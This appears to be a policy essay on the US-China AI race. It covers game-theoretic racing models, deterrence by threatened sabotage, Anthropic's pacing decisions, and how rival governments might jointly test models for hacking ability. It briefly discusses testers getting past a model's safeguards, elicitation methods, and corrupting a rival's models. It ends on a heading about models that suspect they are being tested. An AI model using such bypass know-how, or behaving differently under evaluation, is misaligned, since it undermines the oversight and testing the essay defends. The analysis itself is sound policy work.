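AI also does badly on Jervis's other variable. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but nobody can tell from the picture whether the chips inside are training a medical assistant or a hacking agent, and one model can be both. So the race to build frontier models falls near the most dangerous corner of the table. Some measures are easier to recognise as defensive, such as repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and improving an operator's ability to interrupt a system. A government alarmed by a foreign breakthrough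 can take them without giving its rival much new reason for fear. Protecting model weights from theft is less clearly defensive, because it keeps them away from criminals but also preserves a lead.

AI also differs from most weapons, such as tanks, in how much it may endanger the country that builds it. A misaligned AI system threatens its owner as well as other countries, which gives even a selfish state a reason to hold back.

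### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race towards the most powerful AI or to restrain themselves. If only one races, it becomes the sole leader, which is worth +10 to it and −10 to the other. If both make the same choice, neither leads and each gets 0. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each state's payoff. Its probability is 2% if neither races, 15% if one does and 20% if both do. These numbers are invented to make the reasoning easy to check.

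A state that races alone can expect 10 − (0.15 × 100) = −5. Its restrained rival gets −10 − 15 = −25. The full set of expected payoffs, with A's given first, is:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | −2, −2 | −25, −5 |
| **A races** | −5, −25 | −20, −20 |

If A expects B to restrain itself, A should do the same, because −2 is better than −5. If A expects B to race, A should race, because −20 is better than −25. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the states reach depends on trust. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

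Whether A should restrain itself depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. Let q be that probability. A's expected payoff is −2q − 25(1 − q) from restraint and −5q − 20(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better only when q is greater than 62.5%. A government that is 60% confident that its rival will restrain itself will therefore race, although it would prefer that neither did.

A breakthrough can lower that confidence without changing any of the payoffs. If Washington takes a Chinese advance as proof that Beijing is racing, its confidence that Beijing will hold back may fall from 70% to 50%, and restraint stops making sense. Beijing will then hear American officials call for a faster race and become less confident that Washington will hold back. The competitive framing can therefore help cause the race it describes. The shared-hazard framing can slow this process, but only if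 officials have some evidence that the other side will hold back.

### Why total risk is the wrong number

Racing is worth 10 points to A whatever B does, because it either wins A the lead or denies it to B. Racing also reduces A's expected score by 100 points times the probability of catastrophe it adds. So A should race if its own decision adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk, and hold back if it adds more. Small changes to the probabilities can produce quite different games.

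| Risk if neither, one or both race | Added by racing if the rival restrains itself | Added by racing if the rival races | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 15%, 20% | 13 points | 5 points | Do what the rival does |
| 2%, 11%, 20% | 9 points | 9 points | Race |
| 2%, 8%, 20% | 6 points | 12 points | Do the opposite of the rival |
| 2%, 15%, 30% | 13 points | 15 points | Restrain |
| 32%, 45%, 50% | 13 points | 5 points | Do what the rival does |

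If the risk is 11% when only one state races, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of −20 when they could have had −2. If that risk is 8%, the game is chicken, in which each state wants to be the only one racing but would rather give way than have both race. If a race between two states carries a 30% risk, each should hold back even if it expects the other to cheat.

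The last row adds 30 percentage points to every probability in the original game, but the best policy stays the same. So an official who believes that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe has a reason to slow down only if the country's own racing makes a catastrophe more likely. The argument "if we don't build it, they will" therefore holds if China would take the same risks whatever the United States did, but fails if American pressure makes Chinese developers hurry, or if a second group of hasty developers makes an accident much more likely.

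Whether a state races also depends on what it stands to gain by leading and lose by trailing. If sole leadership were worth +50 to the leader and −50 to the rival, a state would race unless racing added more than 50 points to the risk. People who disagree about racing may therefore agree about how dangerous AI is but differ over how bad a Chinese lead would be.

### When the rival starts ahead

So far A could always cancel B's lead by racing, but after a foreign breakthrough it might race and still fail to catch up. Suppose B is ahead and keeps racing. With the original numbers, restraint gives A −25, while racing gives it −20 if it catches up and −30 if it doesn't. Racing is therefore better for A only if it has a more than even chance of catching up. If the chance is one in four, racing yields −27.5 on average, and A has made a catastrophe more likely while probably remaining behind.

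Being behind is not by itself a reason to race, and a small gap is a better reason than a large one. This weakens arguments for a crash programme that rely on the size of a rival's lead. A country that is behind may also be able to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, but when technological leadership is very valuable, this depends on the size of the gap.

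### Closeness, hostility and information

Real states choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

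Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the second-place team must set its safety Δ below the leader's level, s, for a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to lower its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the project has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that to 60%.

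The model also has an odd result about information. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The comparisons are more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows what μ is for AI. Ignorance of capabilities is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is close to winning has less reason to take risks. When teams know their own capabilities, disclosing everyone's can reduce or increase the danger, depending on the enmity between teams and how much capability matters.

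*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the state with the highest score always wins. It adds a quantity called decisiveness, or m, which measures how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. In its formula, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting raises a state's chance of winning by more.

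Publishing capabilities then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they discover they are close. In the main simulation, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. This matters for joint testing, which could show two governments exactly how close they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is another version of an existing one, which fairly describes many new frontier models.

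The paper's example of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly and by 1961 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The race might have been less intense if Moscow had credibly revealed how few it had. The paper's example of openness between close competitors is Sputnik, a public success that led Washington to speed up a satellite programme it had neglected. R1 resembles Sputnik in that its open release showed everyone how small the gap was. But the historical cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, one for each combination of information and distance, so they don't test it.

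In another version of the model, the losing state's experiments can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to AI, where the company in second place also releases its models.

Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion about close races. In their model, states learn over time, and each can deploy its most powerful technology now, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting lets a state learn how to achieve the same performance more safely, a benefit that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Two evenly matched hostile states may therefore be fairly cautious. The danger comes from a laggard that badly wants to win and has a decent chance if it deploys something it doesn't yet understand. A laggard gives up if it has no real chance and waits if it doesn't much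 mind losing.

This complicates the policy of holding a rival back. Keeping China far behind might discourage its developers from trying, but keeping it slightly behind might encourage them to take more risks. The same would be true of the United States if it fell behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as general advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In all three models, less enmity either lowers risk or leaves it unchanged.

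They also find that a safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 17% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. A safety technique that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore do more harm than good, by making both sides willing to deploy. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would deploy anyway. This is mildly encouraging for sharing safety research between the United States and China, since their hostility makes the research more likely to reduce the danger.

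These models treat a state as one decision-maker, but companies do most of the racing. They also leave out inspections and enforceable treaties. They are mainly useful for showing which facts an argument for or against racing depends on.

### The case for staying ahead

The best argument for acceleration is that a large lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead can stop for a year to solve a safety problem and still be ahead, while one level with its rival can't safely stop for even a month. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this argument, since the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to have a lead large enough to get safety right, and feared a close finish in which neither side could risk slowing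 down to be careful.

Even someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may accept this argument, because they may want the most careful developers to reach the dangerous stage well before others do. Those developers could then study the systems that cause the problems, and use them to repair software and strengthen other defences before a less careful developer caught up.

A lead may also deter coercion. A government with much stronger AI than anyone else could threaten to disable another country's power grid or make its nuclear forces useless. The threatened country could resist if its own AI were about as strong, and could protect its allies if its AI were stronger, while restraint would offer no comparable protection.

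Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a version of this case since at least January 2025. Soon after R1 appeared that month, he defended export controls on chips as a way to stop China from matching the United States in powerful AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that a leading company can lead the rest of the industry to adopt better safety practices, because competitors copy whatever attracts staff and customers. He acknowledges that being ahead has the drawback of speeding up the whole field.

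But Amodei no longer wants to go as fast as possible. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His plan also includes coordination with China on safety and continued export controls, so it would keep the lead partly by slowing China down.

A country can gain a lead in AI by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but speeding up can also bring the danger closer. Suppose two countries are each four years from a dangerous kind of AI. If one accelerates, it might arrive in two years and its rival in three. It can then pause for a year without losing its lead, but the dangerous system may exist after three years instead of four. Delaying its rival by a year would have given it the same lead and left the danger four years away. An accelerationist can reply that a year spent studying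 nearly finished systems is worth more than a year spent guessing about them. That may be true, but the country gets this benefit only if it actually pauses.

### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify an AI race are reasons to avoid one. Supporters of racing often assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions, but argue that China would then see an American race as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. A race would also leave less time to work out how to keep the systems under control, and the winning government would hold a power that could undermine its own democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a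 trust dilemma, so cooperation is in the interest of both.

The argument about war is strong against anyone who expects total victory, but weaker against someone who expects a more ordinary military advantage, since China would not start a war over that. The claim about the trust dilemma also needs numerical support, because changing the risk of a lone race from 15% to 11% in the game above turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a trust dilemma, the two sides can fail to cooperate if neither trusts the other enough.

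*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also addresses war, arguing that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate. This seems plausible, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and both countries already have plans for a conflict there. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This matches the version of the game in which a race between two states carries a 30% risk, and neither needs to trust the other.

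*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recommends deterrence and some forms of cooperation as alternatives to racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Deterrence matters because a critic of racing has to explain what would stop a country that raced anyway.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

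*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could deter governments from trying to build superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that builds superintelligence endangers everyone's survival if it loses control of it, and its rivals' survival even if it keeps control. Another great power therefore has good reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Each government knows this, and so hesitates to start.

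*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate. A state could begin with cyberattacks, then corrupt the rival's models, and in an extreme case destroy data centres or the supply chain for chips. The paper cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's as precedents. These show that states do sabotage dangerous technology, but they are less informative about two nuclear powers at peace, each able to sabotage the other.

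The threat of sabotage can remove the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone racer brings an 11% risk, racing alone is worth 10 − 11 = −1, compared with −2 for mutual restraint. If sabotage would deprive the racer of its lead half the time, the lead is worth only 5 on average, and racing alone falls to −6. A state that holds back while the other races can then expect −5 − 11 = −16, which is better than the −20 from racing too. Restraint is therefore the best policy whatever the other side does, even if sabotage does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Neither state has to trust the other's intentions, but each has to believe that the sabotage would work often enough. The calculation also leaves out the harm from any retaliation.

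*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that this is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and damage it. Both conditions are doubtful. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not an improvement in training methods, and R1 surprised American officials. It is also unclear where the forbidden line would be. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a project training ordinary commercial models may approach superintelligence gradually. The attacking state could strike too late, or strike a project that was never a threat. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that the scheme needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence.

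Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum like that mutual deterrence slows both sides, but they worry about escalation. Better security at AI companies keeps model weights away from thieves and spies. However, if companies become very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, a government that wants to stop a project may have only missiles left. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan would therefore work best if companies were secure against criminals but vulnerable to foreign governments, which is a difficult level of security to aim for.

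### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

The case for a lead depends on what the leader does with it. A country that uses every month of its advantage to move further ahead has gained no time for safety. Anthropic gave a small example of using time for safety instead in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

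On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical American lead, but its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI may advance. The model's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days, or around 1% of the lead, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

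The delay is still useful, because six weeks of security work can protect the weights even if research elsewhere in the company goes on as before. It also gives up almost none of the lead, which makes it well worth doing but weak evidence that a leader would make a large sacrifice.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which AI helps to build better AI. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. By the same estimate, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the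 first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found something similar for superintelligence, which a 60-day wait would delay by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement adds little independent support. They explain that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both of these delays are much shorter than that.

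Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more sympathetic, noting that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This could matter more than the delay because it increases the amount of safety work done in the time available.

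Anthropic's choices are weak evidence of what other companies would do, since it had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and has long presented itself as unusually careful. An American lead over China also belongs to several competing companies, so even a careful one can't use it for safety on its own. If the company in front pauses for six months and the next is three months behind, the leader will lose first place long before China catches up. The companies would have to slow down together, probably under a law that applied to all of them.

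Amodei proposes such a law, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that an American slowdown alone could last long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

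The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If a few months are enough, an American lead could allow that time, as long as the companies slowed down together. If it takes five years, a lead of six to twelve months will run out long before the work is finished, and the United States will need China to slow down too.

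## Joint evaluation by rival governments

Whether a country races or slows down, it needs to know what its rival's models can do. In a joint evaluation, two or more governments test AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour under an agreed procedure. A government alarmed by a foreign breakthrough could learn from the evaluation whether its alarm is justified. Rivals find joint evaluation difficult because that government could also learn how to copy or use the breakthrough.

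### Four forms, from reports to shared access

| Form | Access it needs | What each side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging results | None beyond what each side's testers already have | Whatever the other side chooses to report |
| Running the same tests separately | Agreed tests and settings | How the scores compare, if both followed the procedure |
| Testing through a third country | A host that both trust with the model and the tests | The host's findings, perhaps without the details |
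| Testing one model together | Shared use of the model, the tools and the records | How the model behaves, and how the other side tests |

Governments can easily exchange results, but the one that receives a report can't tell what the sender left out. A report is most believable when it embarrasses the sender, as DeepSeek's own jailbreaking figures did.

Running the same tests separately works best with open models, because each government can repeat any result it doubts. With closed models, each government may be able to properly test only its own country's systems, and would then have to trust the other's scores.

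A third country could run tests that neither rival would let the other run. Singapore is a plausible host because it has led several international testing exercises and has working relations with both governments. But the host would hold both sides' secrets, so each would have a reason to spy on it.

Testing one model together is the most informative form of joint evaluation, and so far it has happened between allies. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 this way.

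A reciprocal arrangement would give China more new access than it would give the United States, at least for models already released. CAISI can already test China's many open models without asking Beijing, while the leading American models are mostly closed. Washington would have more to gain if Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, or if it wanted to examine a model before its release.

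### What friendly governments have learned

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the main international network of government testers: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety" and describes the narrower job of working out how to measure AI systems reliably.

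In its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared methods. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, on testing in different languages.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how British, European Union and Australian testers gave two open models the same hacking puzzles, from the public collections Cybench and Intercode. They began with identical settings, allowing ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. One model became less accurate when the testers raised its temperature, which makes output more random, while the other hardly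 changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the testers' own virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, in nine languages including Mandarin. The testers used two AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages.

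Even in these public tests, run by governments that trust one another, faulty machines and small choices could affect the scores. If American and Chinese testers got different results for the same model, each might suspect the other of cheating when the cause was a temperature setting. They would do better to agree on the procedure before a crisis than during one. The network's guide to automated testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), could help because it is public and Chinese testers can follow it without joining the network.

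### China's position and the talks with Washington

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Because the association is a coalition of existing bodies, a foreign government trying to arrange a test might still have to ask which of them could represent the Chinese government.

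Researchers have gone further than governments. The first Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, came out of a conference that included people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The participants agreed on what needs study, which helps prepare for joint tests, but they could not commit any government to running them.

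The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under President Trump in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention such testing. Afterwards, Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent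 says* (2026).

Exchanging methods is less intrusive than any form of joint evaluation in the table, because neither side has to report results. Neither government has publicly announced a joint test of a model.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company has an unreleased, closed model that seems able to find unknown flaws in common software and write programs to exploit them. Beijing offers Washington a joint test. (The company could just as well be American, in which case the two governments would swap roles.)

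The testers first need a question whose answer would change what somebody does. UK AISI reports that France's national evaluation institute gives similar advice to evaluators with limited resources. The testers could ask whether the model would help a criminal of ordinary skill break into ordinary companies more often than the models anyone can already download. Asking how good the model is at hacking would be too broad, and an honest answer would interest both countries' armed forces.

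The two sides could easily agree to test the model on public puzzles, but it may have seen the answers in training. Unrepaired flaws in real software would be more realistic, but every success would produce a working cyberweapon. The testers could instead use flaws that software companies discovered and fixed after the model's training ended. They could also invent a company network for the tests, so that neither side would have to copy its own power companies' networks. Each side could write half the tasks and keep them secret until the day of the test, so that the developer couldn't rehearse.

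Evaluators also need to make enough attempts to detect an attack that the model completes only occasionally. If the model succeeds one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that it will fail ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With 30 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 4%.

The company would almost certainly refuse to send its weights to the United States. It could host the tests in its own data centre and give American testers access through an interface, or it could put a copy of the model in a sealed facility in a third country. Even testing through an interface would produce records useful for distillation, because they would contain the model's reasoning and could be very large. Forty puzzles with ten attempts each, at up to 2.5 million tokens an attempt, could use as much as a billion tokens. The two governments therefore have to decide beforehand who keeps the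 records, and perhaps have the host destroy most of them.

The American testers also have secrets to protect, including their elicitation methods. These methods use instructions, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to perform at its best, and a good one can make the rival's other models more capable too. If the Americans withhold their best methods, the test may underestimate the danger. They could use those methods in a closed session and report only the scores, but the Chinese side would then have to trust scores it could not check.

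Both governments could then publish one statement of the agreed results and settings, and each could add its own interpretation. The statement might say only whether the model had crossed agreed thresholds. This would hide exactly how far apart the two countries were, which matters because governments that discover they are close may race harder. Details of successful attacks should go only to the owners of the software.

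The two sides also need to settle the consequences before they see the scores. One reasonable bargain would be:

| Result | What Beijing does | What Washington does |
|---|---|---|
| No more useful to criminals than downloadable models | Lets the release go ahead | Drops any emergency measures aimed at the model |
| More useful, but the safeguards hold | Keeps the weights private and limits who can use the model | Warns companies to repair their software |
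| More useful, and the safeguards fail | Delays the release until a second test | Shares what its testers learned about the failure |

A joint test is probably not worth the exposure unless its result could change what both governments do. Beijing would have to be willing to delay a successful Chinese company, and Washington to tell Congress that a frightening Chinese model was no special danger.

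### Why reassuring inspections are dangerous

Joint testing faces a problem that has blocked many arms control agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often fail to limit expensive arms races, even when both would benefit, because of the inspections an agreement would require. Inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for this failure, but an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

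In their model, one state is tempted to arm secretly. Each secret attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G, but it also becomes obvious to the other state. A failed attempt comes to light with probability τ. If the other state finds out either way, the cheat loses S, the value of the agreement. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

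[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With λ = 0.2, G = 30, k = 1 and S = 10, the gain is 5 and the loss is 2 + 8τ, so the agreement holds if the other state would detect at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If that state's satellites and spies would detect only 20%, it also needs inspectors. But the inspectors may learn so much that their own government would gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting what they found. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would detect enough cheating without revealing that much.

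Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered battleships and other large warships, whose construction spies could verify. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

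A joint hacking test has the same difficulty. American testers who learned how to get past a Chinese model's safeguards could help the developer repair them. They could also tell an intelligence agency, which might use the method against Chinese offices that relied on the model. The developer can't easily get help with repairs without taking that risk.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily an inspector can tell its civilian and military uses apart, and on how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy. Nearly every technology has both kinds of use, and states have still managed to limit many of them. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes a lot of other information when the technology is widespread. AI is hard to control for both reasons, since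 its uses are hard to tell apart and both countries' armed forces are adopting it.

This is a stronger argument against a treaty on military AI than against the test in the example. The testers there need to know what a criminal could do with the model, and they can study that on an invented network without knowing whether the Chinese army uses it. But the argument still partly applies to the test, because a model that is good at breaking into companies is probably useful against governments too, and its score is some evidence of both abilities.

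### Which work rivals can share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared the risks of rivals cooperating on four kinds of safety work: verification research, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Working together might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged cooperation on verification research and protocols less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise governments to avoid the latter two.

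Protocols look like the easiest form of cooperation because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Rival governments can agree on a definition of an AI incident, for instance, without anyone opening a data centre. The main danger is that governments and companies may push for standards that favour their own industries. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It needn't reveal anything else about the model, though inspectors may see chips and security systems.

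Evaluation is harder because good testing draws out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to improve performance and later became part of how some reasoning models work. A test can also give developers a target to aim at. The risk varies greatly with the subject and method, however. Writing test questions together or testing whether a model produces false or biased content exposes little, while testing hacking ability on a shared system exposes much more. This supports the advice of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

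Sealed computing might reduce the exposure. The developer would load encrypted weights, and the tester encrypted questions, into a protected part of a computer. The machine would decrypt both there, run the test and release only the scores, so neither side would see the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that such an environment can keep test data private.

Rivals would also have to trust the equipment used in the evaluation. A Chinese company may suspect that an American chip contains a backdoor, and American testers may suspect the same of a Chinese chip. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults, which would make sabotage harder to hide. Such checking is easier for software than for chips, whose circuits are difficult to inspect after manufacture.

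A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, could also show whether the company had tested one model and released another. Changing even one number in the file produces a different string. The company could publish the hash of the weights it submitted for testing. If it later published the weights, anyone could check that they matched, but if it kept them private, it would need a trusted way to prove which weights its servers were running. Neither method would reveal a more dangerous model that the company had never mentioned.

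### Geneva in 1958 and the nuclear locks

The scientists met in Geneva for about seven weeks in the summer of 1958 and agreed that a control system could detect secret nuclear tests. They proposed about 180 monitoring posts to detect, and usually identify, explosions as small as about five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious events. Their report gave diplomats enough common ground to open negotiations that autumn.

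The agreement on underground tests was soon in dispute. The experts had relied heavily on measurements from one underground explosion in Nevada. New American tests that October indicated that more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had thought. When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected them of trying to back out of the experts' agreement. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered at most three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest kind to monitor from abroad. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account well.

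The Geneva talks are encouraging because rivals with very little trust agreed on a technical procedure. But knowledge about AI changes much faster than seismology did, so American and Chinese testers should expect their first agreed method to turn out partly wrong. They would need to agree at the start on how either side can present new evidence and how often to revise the tests. They also have no equivalent of a seismograph, since a closed model gives no outward sign of what it can do.

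In 1988, thirty years after Geneva, the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to joint testing. In the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which came into force in 1990. It took place 14 years after the treaty was signed, when relations had improved greatly, so it is weak evidence that governments can arrange such access quickly or during a hostile period.

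In his 2024 article "Keep your enemies safer", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when states share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not need access to Soviet weapons in return. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

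More complicated technology is harder to share because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding argues that scientists need to cooperate closely on technical work to build enough trust to pass this knowledge on.

AI testing depends on knowledge that can be written down and on skill that comes from practice. A government can send its rival a list of test questions or a warning about a common mistake, much as Washington shared the early locks. Getting a model to show its full ability, or noticing that a failure came from a broken machine, takes experience. Exchanging documents might therefore improve Chinese and American testing a little, but a larger improvement would require testers from the two countries to work together for some time.

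### When a model suspects a test

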